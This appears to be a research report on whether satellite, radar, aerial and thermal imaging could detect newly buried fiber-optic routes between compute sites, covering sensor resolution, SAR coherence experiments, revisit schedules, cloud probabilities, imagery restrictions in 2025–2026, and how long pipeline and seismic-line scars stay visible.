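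Albedo, which builds imaging satellites, rates the best commercial satellite imagery at 6 to 7 on the NIIRS scale in *What is NIIRS*. That is good enough to detect an open trench and tell a backhoe from a bulldozer. It is slightly below the rating needed for a manhole cover, though Zayo's vaults would be larger targets than most manholes.

None of these tasks amounts to identifying fiber, because a small water main, gas line or power cable can go into the same kind of trench, and crews can plow some of them in with similar machines. To see the conduit itself, an analyst would need an image rated about 8.5, taken in the few hours before the crew buried it, and the conduit could still be meant for a power cable. In most cases the analyst would have to reason from context. A line is more likely to be fiber if it runs between two compute sites, has vaults every half mile and passes no pumping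 stations or houses, but a builder can leave out the vault lids or run the line past a village.

### What a national satellite could resolve

Governments have sharper satellites than companies do, and physics sets a limit on how sharp they can be. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through a telescope, so each point on the ground becomes a small blurred disc in the image. A larger mirror makes the disc smaller. For a satellite looking straight down, the closest two points can be without merging is

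1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror diameter.

For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, an altitude of 250 km and a mirror 2.4 m across, that gives

1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 250,000 m ÷ 2.4 m ≈ 0.07 m, or 7 cm.

Only the wavelength used to calculate the resolution limit is certain. The United States keeps the capabilities of its KH-11 reconnaissance satellites secret, and outsiders infer the mirror's size partly from similarities with the Hubble Space Telescope. Some estimates of the mirror size on later satellites are closer to 3 m, which would improve the resolution limit to about 5.6 cm.

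The altitude matters even more, because these satellites follow elongated orbits. Outside observers estimate that one of them ranges from 276 to 1,010 km above the ground. With a 2.4 m mirror, its resolution limit would be about 8 cm at the lowest altitude and 28 cm at the highest, where it would be no better than a good commercial satellite. Atmospheric turbulence blurs the image further, and looking sideways lengthens the distance to the target, so 7 cm is the best case for the assumed mirror.

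This extra sharpness would help most with microtrenches and plow furrows. It would help little in detecting a strip several meters wide, though it might reveal vault lids or the equipment in a crew's trucks.

### Radar and the phase of an echo

SAR can detect disturbed soil in a way that optical sensors cannot. Each radar pixel adds up the echoes of many small objects, such as clods, stones and stems. The sum has a brightness and a phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the radar passes again along nearly the same path and nothing on the ground has moved, the echoes add up in almost the same way. If a machine has turned the soil over, they add up differently and the phase becomes unpredictable, even if the pixel is just as bright as before.

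Coherence measures how well the phases of the two images agree. Hammer, Kuny and Thiele (2021), in *Enhancing Coherence Images for Coherent Change Detection*, give the standard formula:

γ = |Σ z₁z₂*| ÷ √(Σ|z₁|² × Σ|z₂|²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values of the same pixel in the first and second images. Each is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the strength of the echo and whose angle is its phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of z₂'s angle, so the angle of each product z₁z₂* is the phase difference between the two images. The sums run over a small window of neighboring pixels.

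In a window of four equally bright pixels, the coherence is 1 if the phase differences are all 30 degrees, because the four arrows line up, and 0 if they are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, because the arrows cancel. Random phases rarely cancel completely. With a window of 7 by 7 pixels, Hammer and colleagues found an average coherence of about 0.1 for unrelated images, and about 0.2 with the processing they used for their data.

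The window has a cost. As *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) explains, combining several pixels makes a coherence image coarser than the radar images behind it. A narrow line shares its window with undisturbed ground. If the line covers a fraction f of the window and has lost all coherence, and everything in the window is equally bright, the result is roughly

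measured coherence ≈ (1 − f) × coherence of the surroundings.

This is the radar version of the mixing problem. It is also why the surroundings must stay still, since a line with no coherence cannot stand out from ground that has none either. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020) notes that moving leaves and stems lower coherence. In *Beyond Backscatter* (2026), farmland lost much of its coherence between satellite passes, while buildings kept theirs. An analyst therefore usually needs another pair of images from before the suspected work to learn how much coherence the place normally loses.

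### Experiments with radar on disturbed ground

*Coherent Change Detection* (Preiss and Stacy, 2006) reports two radar flights, 24 hours apart, over open, lightly grassed fields in Australia. The radar had a wavelength of about 3 cm and a resolution of 0.61 by 0.15 m. Between the flights, a rotary hoe churned up a patch 20 m square. The patch was clearly visible in the coherence image, but so were areas of taller, denser grass, and the coherence of the sparser grass had already fallen to about 0.45.

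With the threshold set so that one undisturbed pixel in 20 raised a false alarm, coherence alone detected 23% of the disturbed pixels, the change in brightness detected 42%, and a statistical test that combined brightness and phase detected 71%. A repeat of the experiment in another field, with a gap of two hours, used the rotary hoe and a lawn mower to make strips of various widths. This time brightness did not reveal the hoed strips. With one false alarm in 55 pixels, coherence detected 30% of the pixels in one strip, and the combined test detected 68%.

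Those percentages are shares of pixels, and a line can be obvious when only a third of its pixels register, for the same reason that averaging along a trench works in optical images. But on a grid of 1 m cells, a false-alarm rate of one in 55 produces about 18,000 false alarms per square kilometer, so software would have to discard almost everything that does not form a line. Preiss and Stacy also tuned their combined test with measurements from the ground they had disturbed and the ground around it, and a searcher would have to estimate those values.

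Hammer and colleagues studied marks closer in width to a cable trench. They used two radar images taken from a Learjet about four hours apart over a test range in Germany in 2015. Three trucks with wheels about 0.4 m wide drove across the grass between the flights. The coherence image clearly showed their tracks, which were invisible in the brightness image. The team then filtered noise from the ground around the tracks, which increased the difference in coherence by 47% for a faint track and 28% for a clearer one. After the filtering, line-finding software traced the tracks with fewer gaps.

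The conditions were unusually favorable. The owners had mowed the grass the day before, and the team kept the site as undisturbed as possible. The team also knew where the trucks had gone, and did not report recall for tracks in unknown places. Still, if wheels rolling over short grass leave a trace, a plow with a bulldozer should leave a stronger one. An aircraft might detect it even where the furrow has closed, if it flew before and after the crew worked there and rain or wind did not spoil the comparison.

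Pavement is much less promising. In the Australian images, roads returned so little signal that the radar's own noise dominated their coherence. Noise would probably also dominate the coherence of a slot cut in an asphalt shoulder, so microtrenching is hard to detect with this method as well as with optical satellites.

### Radar from orbit

NISAR, a joint American and Indian satellite launched in July 2025, produces coherence data for nearly all the world's land. According to Rosen (2026), in *NASA ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar Mission*, its main radar has a wavelength of 24 cm and takes images at 3 to 10 m resolution, depending on the mode. It returns to exactly the same orbit every 12 days. The standard products include coherence layers at 20 m or 80 m resolution. Rosen describes the coherence as often good to great, but poor where the surface changes. NASA began releasing calibrated data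 to the public on July 20, 2026, and the complete record is expected by the end of the year, according to *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026).

A cable route would be near or below the detection limit of those standard products. If the surroundings have a coherence of 0.7 and the work destroys it completely in a strip 4.6 m wide, the strip covers 23% of a 20 m cell and lowers the cell's coherence to about 0.54. In an 80 m cell, coherence falls only to 0.66. If the crew disturbs only the 46 cm that the NTIA expects for Zayo's line, coherence in a 20 m cell falls to 0.68, a change that ordinary variation would hide. Analysts can calculate coherence from the sharper original images, but they would still need a window of several pixels.

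NASA notes that NISAR's long wavelength can penetrate vegetation, and Rosen lists better coherence in plant cover among its advantages, but it is less sensitive to small movements. If a clod moves 2 cm toward the radar, the echo travels 4 cm less. That is a sixth of a 24 cm wave, a phase shift of 60 degrees, but more than a full cycle of a 3.2 cm wave like the one in Australia. Shallow scraping that would scramble the aircraft's image might only weaken the coherence in NISAR's. The early results that Rosen presents include volcanoes, landslides and moored ships, all far larger than a trench.

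Some commercial radar satellites come much closer to the aircraft radar in wavelength and sharpness. *Monitoring Changes at a Mine Site Using Capella Data and ENVI SARscape*, from the image-processing software vendor NV5 Geospatial, combines brightness with coherence in data from the American company Capella. The combination showed recent excavation and fresh material on storage piles, but it also produced streaks along the sides of the pits, probably because of the viewing angle and the slope. This vendor demonstration covers large earthworks and gives no detection rates, but it shows that the method works from orbit on freshly moved ground.

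Wide-area commercial services often use coarser data. Maxar's *Change Monitoring* describes a monthly service for detecting early construction and earth removal, partly with radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites at a resolution of 20 by 22 m. An amplifier station on a plot 200 feet square would cover about nine pixels of that size, making it much easier to detect than the cable leading to it, which would cover only a small part of each pixel it crossed.

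### Heat

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that the ground gives off. Loose, dry soil conducts heat poorly, so its surface tends to get hotter than packed soil in the sun and cooler at night. The two temperatures cross, usually in the morning and evening, and the contrast disappears for a while. Damp soil complicates the pattern because evaporation cools it.

Hibbitts and colleagues' Maryland test included a mid-infrared camera covering two bands between 3.8 and 5 micrometers, where the signal mixes emitted heat with reflected sunlight. They concluded that mid-infrared images can show disturbed soil more clearly than visible images. Like the results from their other cameras, this one comes from patches of bare ground at close range.

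Research on finding landmines from drones suggests how much timing and altitude matter. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) combined color and thermal images and scored the results by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100% that accounts for both missed mines and false alarms. The average score ranged from 29.3% at noon in May to 50.8% on January afternoons. *UAV-based detection of landmines using infrared thermography* (2024), which tested buried mines, found that the detection rate depended on the drone's altitude and that the best height would vary with the camera's resolution. Trench detection is probably also sensitive to season, hour and height, but the mine scores do not apply to trenches because a mine is a compact object and a trench is a long line.

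Diffraction also limits thermal imaging from orbit. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, the 2.4 m mirror at 250 km could separate points no closer than about 1.3 m apart, 18 times the distance in green light. A satellite might detect a wide disturbed strip at the right hour, but narrow trenches require aircraft or drones.

### Which sensor suits which method

The ratings below are estimates based on the widths, formulas and experiments above, since nobody has tested all these combinations. They assume fresh work on open ground, images from before and after the work, and an analyst who already knows where to look. "Likely" means the sensor is likely to show a disturbance, regardless of what the crew buried.

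| Installation method | Optical satellite, 3 m pixels | Optical satellite, 30 cm pixels | Aircraft or best national satellite, about 7 cm | Airborne radar coherence, passes hours apart | NISAR coherence, 20 m cells | Airborne thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trenching | Likely for a wide strip, doubtful for the trench alone | Likely | Likely | Likely on stable ground | Doubtful | Possible at the right hour |
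| Plowing after scraping off brush | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely on stable ground | Doubtful | Possible at the right hour |
| Plowing through firm grass | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely, from machine tracks | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| HDD | Possible at large work areas | Likely at pits and rigs, nothing between | Likely at pits and rigs, nothing between | Possible at work areas | Doubtful, isolated cells | Possible at pits |
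| Microtrenching | Unlikely | Doubtful | Possible | Unlikely on asphalt | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| New cable in existing conduit | Unlikely | Trucks only, during the work | Trucks and perhaps cable reels, during the work | Only where trucks leave the road | Unlikely | Trucks only, during the work |

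## Satellite schedules and archives: how often the ground is seen in time

A sensor that can show a fresh trench will still miss it unless it takes an image while the soil is bare and the sky is clear. Satellite companies advertise how often they could photograph a place, but they usually photograph it less often, and clouds spoil many of the images.

### The fleets in late 2026

The free satellites image land on a fixed schedule, without being requested to. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites cover nearly all land every five days with 10 m pixels, and the American Landsat 8 and 9 do so every eight days with 30 m pixels. These images are more useful for cable work than their pixel sizes suggest, because a strip narrower than a pixel still changes the pixel's brightness. With a contrast of 0.15, a strip 4.6 m wide brightens a Sentinel-2 pixel by about 7% and a Landsat pixel by about 2%. At the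 same contrast, a trench 30 cm wide would change a Sentinel-2 pixel by less than half a percent.

Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites also follow a fixed schedule, and they can see through cloud. Two of them image the whole planet every six days, according to DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The newest, Sentinel-1D, began supplying public data in April 2026 and was due to replace Sentinel-1A after June, according to ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem*. Radar coherence can reveal digging on any day between two passes, whereas an optical satellite has to pass while the soil still looks different. But Sentinel-1's pixels are too coarse for most cable work.

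The main source of daily images is the American company Planet Labs. Its small Dove satellites have covered all land almost every day since 2017, according to the company's *PlanetScope*. Planet Labs says they can image up to 300 million square kilometers a day, about twice the world's land area. The company describes the images as 3 m data, but NASA lists the GSD as about 3.7 m directly below the satellite.

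Sharper satellites cover much less ground, and their operators must choose where to point them. Vantor, formerly Maxar, has ten satellites that can photograph more than 3.5 million square kilometers a day at 30 cm resolution. It advertises 15 visits a day to the same place, but only some locations get that many, according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). Four of the six newest satellites fly in tilted orbits that never cross the far north.

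Planet also has about 15 SkySats, which take 50 cm images on request. According to NASA, each one returns to a place every four to five days and photographs 2.3 targets a minute, each 6.6 by 10 km. A 500 km route would need 50 targets laid end to end, or about 22 minutes of imaging. At its altitude, a SkySat keeps a region in view for only a few minutes at a time, so it would need several passes to cover the route.

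Planet launched five of its newer Pelican satellites in 2025 and three more in 2026, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Three AI-Enabled High-Resolution Imaging Satellites Expand Sovereign Intelligence Network*. The Next Web describes a planned fleet of 32 that could revisit any point up to ten times a day. Another planned fleet, Owl, would probably help more in a search for cable, because it would also cover places nobody already suspected. Planet Labs expects it to provide near-daily coverage at about 1 m, which would make a 4.6 m strip four or five pixels wide.

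The sharpest radar satellites now have a resolution of 25 cm. Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has five of them in its Foresight fleet, all fully operational since June, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. The Finnish company Iceye helped build them and sells its own radar images. At their finest setting, such satellites typically image an area only a few kilometers across. A fleet's revisit rate overstates how often it can measure coherence, because not every visit repeats an earlier path.

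Few sellers publish prices. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) puts a single high-resolution image from the French company Airbus in the low hundreds of dollars. Customers of one reseller have to ask for a quote to order new Vantor images, according to LAND INFO's *Vantor Worldview Legion 30cm Global High Resolution Satellite Imagery*. A blank cell in the table means the source gives no figure.

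| Fleet | GSD or resolution | Stated revisit | Stated area per day | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m | 8 days | Most land, on a fixed schedule | Free | Mission specification |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | Most land, on a fixed schedule | Free | Mission specification |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | About 20 m | 6 days | Fixed schedule | Free | DLR |
| PlanetScope | 3–3.7 m | Near-daily | 300–350 million km² | | Planet Labs, NASA |
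| SkySat | 50 cm | More than once a day | | | Planet Labs |
| Vantor | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day in some places | Over 3.5 million km² | By quote | Vantor, LAND INFO |
| Airbus | High resolution | | | Low hundreds of dollars per image | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Foresight (radar) | 25 cm | | | | Kelevitch |

### Passes, images and clear images

In May 2018 Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the imagery company BlackSky tried to photograph one industrial plant as often as they could for two weeks. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues report in *Detection via Persistence* that the team ordered 33 images from seven satellite operators and received 26, or 79% (the paper gives 83%). That was about two a day, including six in 25 hours, and each image took almost two days on average to arrive. BlackSky predicted at the time that a fleet it had not yet launched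 would provide up to 30 imaging opportunities a day by 2020.

The plant was an easy target because it was large, its location was known and it was under construction throughout. But the images were harder to line up because they came from different cameras at different angles. The team could see thousands of changes in fewer than 50 images and analyzed only a fraction of them.

Capacity matters much less if the analyst knows where to look. A corridor 500 km long and 10 km wide covers 5,000 square kilometers, about 0.14% of what Vantor can photograph in a day at 30 cm. Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* gives the width of one WorldView Legion image strip as 10 km, so one strip might cover a corridor that runs along the satellite's path, while a corridor that runs across the path would need many short strips. Photographing all of China once would use the whole fleet's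 30 cm capacity for almost three days, and clouds would force the operators to repeat much of the work.

Cloud cover over land averages about 55%, according to measurements from the MODIS cameras on two NASA satellites. It differs greatly between deserts and rainforests, and between seasons. A seller may also deliver an image that is mostly clear but has a cloud over the one field the buyer needs to see.

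Archives let an analyst see the past, but only at places that a satellite has already photographed. Sub-meter archives have the most images of cities, military bases and other places that customers pay to watch, while a rural road verge can go for years without an image. Planet's 3 m archive has much more even coverage, so an analyst who becomes suspicious in October can check whether a line across a field first appeared in June. Outside researchers found Chinese missile silos in 2021 by searching the same kind of imagery.

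The ends of a link between compute sites are likely to have better coverage than the middle. In *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026), Vantor offers investors and utilities repeated images of data centers, substations and transmission corridors, but doesn't mention fiber routes.

### The odds of a clear image

Suppose a satellite passes every day and has a chance p of getting a clear image. The chance of missing on one day is 1 − p. If each day's weather is independent, the chance of missing on all d days that the work stays visible is (1 − p)^d, so

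chance of at least one clear image = 1 − (1 − p)^d.

If the chance of a clear image on any given day (p) is 40%, a little below what the global cloud average would suggest, work visible for three days has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of appearing in at least one clear image. For work visible for ten days, the chance is 99.4%.

Real weather is less favorable, because cloudy days tend to come in runs. Suppose 40% of days are still clear, but the chance that a cloudy day is followed by another is 80% instead of 60%. The chance that all d days are cloudy is then 0.6 × 0.8^(d − 1), which is 8% over ten days, about 13 times the chance with independent weather. The table also includes a satellite that passes only every five days, as Sentinel-2 does, with independent weather. Work visible for three days then has a 60% chance of coinciding with a pass, cloudy or clear.

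| Time visible | Daily pass, independent weather | Daily pass, cloudy days in runs | Pass every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 days | 78% | 62% | 24% |
| 10 days | 99.4% | 92% | 64% |

Crews close most trenches within a day, so the one-day row applies to the open trench and the machines at any one spot. The disturbed strip usually stays visible for longer, and if scars last for months, even a satellite that rarely revisits would have many chances to image them. A builder could try to avoid being seen by working in the cloudiest season, but wet ground slows heavy machines and makes their tracks deeper.

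These are only the chances that a clear image exists. If a person or software notices the line in half of the clear images, p drops to 20%, and the chance of success falls to 49% for three days and 89% for ten. Even those figures may be too high, because a line too faint to notice one day is probably still faint the next.

Satellites are far more likely to capture part of a long route than all of it. If crews dig a route in ten stretches at different times, so that each has its own weather, and each stretch stays visible for three days, then each has a 78% chance of appearing in a clear image. The chance of missing all ten is about one in 4.5 million, but the chance of capturing all ten is only 0.784¹⁰, or 9%. If each stretch stays visible for ten days, the chance of capturing all ten rises to 94%.

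The same cloud may cover neighboring stretches of the line, which makes it more likely that the images show all of them or none. But one good image is often enough to start with, because the analyst can then order sharper images in both directions along the line. The search is harder where the crew drilled.

### Aircraft and consent

Aircraft can fly below high cloud and take sharper images than satellites, but most aerial surveys are infrequent. The US Department of Agriculture's aerial program photographs the continental United States every two to three years, generally with 60 cm pixels. The flights take place in the growing season, when leaves hide the ground in woodland. Commercial firms photograph large cities several times a year with pixels smaller than 10 cm, but they photograph the countryside much less often. A government could send its own aircraft at short notice to check a domestic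 route before and after suspected work.

Abroad, it would need consent. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, consent in advance to unarmed observation flights over their territory by other members. Each flight requires at least 72 hours' notice and carries representatives of the host country. The finest resolution allowed is 30 cm for optical cameras, 50 cm for infrared sensors and 3 m for radar. An optical camera at that limit could show most disturbed strips, but the radar would be far coarser than the one that Preiss and Stacy flew over Australian fields. A crew could hide its machines during the three days' notice, but grass would not regrow over 50 miles of bare soil in that time.

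The treaty is still in force, mainly among European countries. But the United States left in November 2020, Russia left in December 2021 and China never joined, so the treaty offers no access to the two countries with the most AI computing power. An AI agreement could provide for its own overflights, and rival states have accepted such terms before.

### What national satellites might add

A state with its own imaging satellites can get images without a company's permission, but how much ground those satellites cover is mostly secret. The US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites, says it launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, but it doesn't publish how many of them take pictures, how much land they image in a day or how it ranks requests.

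The ranking may matter most because a narrow, very sharp camera can photograph only a small share of the land it passes over, and a possible cable trench would compete with missile bases and troop movements. During the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. A cable search would probably lose priority during a crisis.

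The United States also buys commercial images on a large scale. Its portal for distributing them has more than 400,000 users and serves over 55 partner nations, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Commercial images are easier to share because they are unclassified, whereas a state that found an undeclared route with a secret satellite might be unwilling to show the evidence to the other parties.

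Smaller national fleets are better documented. According to Kelevitch, Turkey's sharpest satellite has a resolution of 0.7 m and passes over Turkish territory about every two days, and Pakistan launched five satellites in the 16 months to April 2026. Fleets of this size could watch a few suspected routes, but these figures are not evidence that they could search a large country for cable.

### When imagery is withheld

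In March 2025, the American agency that runs the imagery portal suspended Ukraine's access after President Trump paused intelligence sharing. Ukraine could still buy images directly from companies, Breaking Defense reported. Users regained access by March 12, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. A verifier that gets its images through another government could lose access in the same way.

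The restrictions of 2026 were much broader. A week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days. On March 11 it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On April 4, at the request of the US government, it began withholding the images indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the hold covered images dating back to March 9. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but it was already applying its own limits in parts of the region.

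Planet began reopening its archive in the summer, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described the archive as only partly restored and reported that the limits had reached Gaza and southern Lebanon, far from Iran.

A fixed delay in releasing images does little harm to a cable search. The crew may have moved on after 14 days, but the images taken while it was working will still be released. An indefinite hold is much worse, because an analyst might not see the disturbed strip until plants had covered it, and would then have no earlier images for comparison. A verifier should download and keep its own copies of images along likely routes as they appear, including those that show no construction.

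Free images can be restricted too. In July 2026 the European Union agreed to an American request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The coordinates in Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of open sea, so the order affects no images of land. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes that the delay has no end date. In November Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that an investigation had also found a 24-hour lag over Gaza and the West Bank. A one-day lag would hardly affect a search for bare soil, but the EU has shown that it will restrict free data when an ally asks.

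American law gives the government a stronger power, which the industry calls shutter control. Imaging companies need a federal license, and its terms allow the government to order them to withhold images for national security. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power. It may not need to, because it is the companies' largest customer. A verifier that suspected the United States or a close ally of laying an undeclared route would be unwise to rely on American companies alone.

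Other countries' companies can fill some gaps. When American firms stopped supplying images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered them, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said, according to Militarnyi. But a verifier would have to know that such images were genuine. When the *Washington Post* used 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media to count damage at American bases, it checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2, according to Kelevitch. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels can confirm damage to a large building, but they would be little help in deciding whether someone had erased a narrow trench from a sharper image.

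Some governments are buying more control instead. Sweden is paying Planet more than $100 million for satellites of its own, and Germany has bought exclusive use of dedicated satellites, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). This protects a buyer from losing its place to another customer. Kelevitch argues that buyers can still depend on foreign suppliers, citing the United Arab Emirates, which controls where its radar satellites point but built them with a Finnish company subject to European export rules.

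## Follow-up studies: how quickly the scars fade

A satellite is much more likely to catch a disturbed strip that stays visible all summer than one that shows for a few days. Nobody seems to have revisited a buried fiber line to measure how long its scar stayed visible. Ecologists and soil scientists have revisited many pipelines and forest clearings, but most studied whether the plants or soil had recovered, and a scar can still be easy to see after they have.

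In the mid-1980s, oil and gas companies cleared straight lines about 5 m wide through forest in northwestern Alberta for seismic surveys, which use vibrations to map the rock below. A Canadian team checked 22 of these lines for *Ground Validation of Seismic Line Forest Regeneration Assessments Based on Visual Interpretation* (2022). An analyst looked for the lines in satellite images with 1.5 m pixels, and a field crew then measured the trees. The team counted a line as recovered if it had at least 2,000 stems per hectare with an average height of 3 m. Fifteen lines met this standard, but the analyst could still see nine of them in the images.

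All six lines that had vanished from the images ran through areas that loggers had since cut and replanted, so the trees on each line were as tall as those beside it. Every line in mature forest was still visible after about 35 years, probably because the taller trees on either side cast shadows across it. The analyst knew where each line was, so we can't tell from this result how many a blind search would find.

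Satellites can also miss regrowth that has already begun. Many follow-up studies use the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which compares the near-infrared light that leaves reflect strongly with the red light they absorb:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Dense green plants score close to 1 and bare soil not far above 0. Petrovic (2026), in *Climate adjusted time series analysis*, followed a cleared pipeline route in monthly Sentinel-2 images from January 2020 to May 2025. Clearing lowered the index by 0.536, and natural regrowth then raised it by 0.074 a year during 2021 and 2022. At a steady pace, full recovery would take

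0.536 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 7 years.

A drone survey with 2 cm pixels found new plants too small to register in Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels, so a strip that looks bare in a coarse image can already be regrowing.

### Forest

Seismic lines are probably the closest match for a fiber route through trees. Older ones are 5 to 10 m wide, and the strip IXC's machines would have disturbed averaged 4.6 m. *Recovery Rates of Black Spruce and Tamarack on Lowland Seismic Lines* (2025) reports more than 800,000 km of seismic lines in Alberta, so there are plenty to study.

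Wet ground slows regrowth the most. *Regeneration lags and growth trajectories influence passive seismic line recovery* used measurements from 344 Alberta lines to predict how long trees would take to reach 3 m. On uplands, trees would take 3 to 5 years to start growing and another 9 to 13 to reach 3 m, or 12 to 18 years in all. In peatland, they would take 8 to 13 years to start growing and more than 30 in total. These are best-case times, because the model used only the three tallest trees of the most common species at each site.

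*Recovery Rates of Black Spruce and Tamarack* examined five lowland lines, each about 6 m wide and 23 to 48 years old. Black spruce took an average of 38 years to reach 3 m, and tamarack took 33. The study deliberately used lines where some trees had come back, so a typical lowland line may do worse. Heavy machines pack the soil and flatten the small mounds that keep seedlings' roots out of the water, which leaves the line wetter than the forest around it.

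VanRensen (2014) used airborne laser measurements to study 4,350 km of seismic lines in northeastern Alberta. The published version, *Natural regeneration of forest vegetation on legacy seismic lines in boreal habitats*, reported that the wettest places had not recovered after 50 years and predicted that about a third of the existing lines would remain open 50 years later. Wider lines recovered more slowly.

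Since the mid-1990s, survey companies have switched to lines less than 3 m wide, often cut with mulching machines that remove the plants but leave most of the soil undisturbed. A project summary on the CCLM Portal, a Canadian conservation website, covers 188 such lines, 2 to 11 years old, and reports shrubs more than 0.8 m high within ten years. On narrow lines through peatland in British Columbia, trees that survived the cutting averaged 42 cm tall and new ones 11 cm, according to *Low impact line construction retains and speeds recovery*. These lines should close sooner than bulldozed ones, but knee-high trees do little to hide a gap in a mature forest. A cable crew also has to break the soil, so the older, bulldozed lines are the better guide.

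### Desert

In deserts, where plants grow slowly, the evidence covers much longer distances. Terry and Adler (2024), in *Precipitation seasonality and soil texture interact to shape dryland recovery*, studied more than 5,600 km of corridor along four natural gas pipelines built in the deserts of the American West between 1946 and 2011. For each one, bulldozers stripped a corridor up to 35 m wide, and crews buried the pipe, spread the topsoil back and reseeded it. Terry and Adler compared 18,239 pairs of Landsat pixels, one on the corridor and the other on undisturbed ground nearby.

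They estimated that half of the sites would regain their shrub cover within 81 years. Plant productivity, the amount of carbon that plants take up in a year, would recover within 20 years at about 40% of sites, but most of the rest would not recover within 150 years. The projections extend well beyond the data, which stop 73 years after construction, and the models left more than half of the variation between places unexplained. Field surveys at 23 sites along two pipelines, aged 61 and 75 years, found that shrub cover had recovered at 52% of the sites, close to the satellite estimate of 53%.

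Even then, the plants were often different. In warmer deserts, small fast-growing shrubs had replaced the creosote bush and mesquite that dominated the surrounding land. A corridor like that could have as much plant cover as the land around it and still stand out by its color and texture. *Bidirectional recovery patterns of Mojave Desert vegetation in an aqueduct pipeline corridor* (2015) found a similar mismatch 36 years after the aqueduct was built. The 97 m corridor had about as many shrubs as the desert beside it, but their canopies covered less ground.

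More direct evidence of visibility comes from Terry and Adler, who traced the pipelines by hand on satellite images with pixels smaller than 1 m, although they had maps to help them. Tank tracks from 1940s training in the Mojave are also still visible from the air. The tanks dug no trench, so packed soil and crushed plants can be enough to leave a mark for generations.

### Cropland and crop marks

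Tilling a field erases much of the surface scar, sometimes within months. Changes below the surface last longer. Digging a trench can mix pale, clay-rich subsoil into the darker topsoil, and the crew's vehicles pack the ground, making it harder for roots and water to get through. Crops then grow less well over the line, and the scar can reappear every summer.

In *Soil degradation and crop yield declines persist 5 years after pipeline installations*, Brehm and Culman (2023) tested 29 fields in Ohio crossed by three pipelines. The construction corridors were about 50 m wide. The companies had dug out topsoil and subsoil separately and later loosened the ground to a depth of 45 cm. Four to five years after the work, corn yields on the corridors were still 24% lower than on nearby ground in one season and 20% lower in the next. Soybean yields were 7% and 13% lower. The researchers avoided patches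 where the crop looked unusually poor, so the contrast visible from above may sometimes have been greater.

Not every pipeline has this effect. *Pipeline installation effects on soils and plants*, an earlier review by the same researchers, found lower crop yields in 15 of 25 studies, with losses from 6% to 46%. The longest-lasting loss may also have a cause that doesn't apply to fiber. In *Soil productivity and soil health status following reclamation of pipeline corridors*, Muitire (2024) found grain yields still 42% lower 12 years after restoration. Extra fertilizer did little for those crops, but it greatly helped plants grown indoors in soil from the same kind of corridor. Muitire suggests that the operating pipeline itself may be limiting crop growth. A gas pipeline can change the temperature of the soil around it, while a fiber cable barely does.

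Soil compaction without a trench may be a better comparison for a plowed cable. In the field experiment in *Limited resilience of the soil microbiome to mechanical compaction*, compaction reduced crop yields most in the first two growing seasons, and yields had largely recovered by the third.

Old digging can also reappear after decades or centuries as a crop mark, a stripe or outline where plants grow differently over something buried. Halkon (2018) describes how that year's hot, dry summer revealed ancient sites in England, including an Iron Age farmstead in Yorkshire that was invisible from the ground. An old ditch fills with soil that holds more moisture than the ground around it, so during a drought the crop over the ditch stays green while the crop around it turns yellow. The mark may disappear again after rain.

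Farm drainage pipes are closer in width to a fiber trench and can produce the opposite pattern. According to Aarhus University's *Drones map agricultural drainage pipes*, soil above a working drain dries faster after rain, so it looks paler and warms at a different rate. For *Overall results and key findings on the use of UAV visible-color, multispectral*, Allred, Martinez and colleagues (2020) flew drones over 29 fields in the American Midwest. Ordinary color cameras showed at least some of the drains at 48% of the sites, multispectral cameras at 59% and thermal cameras at 69%. A field counted as a success if even one drain showed, so the share of all pipes detected would be lower.

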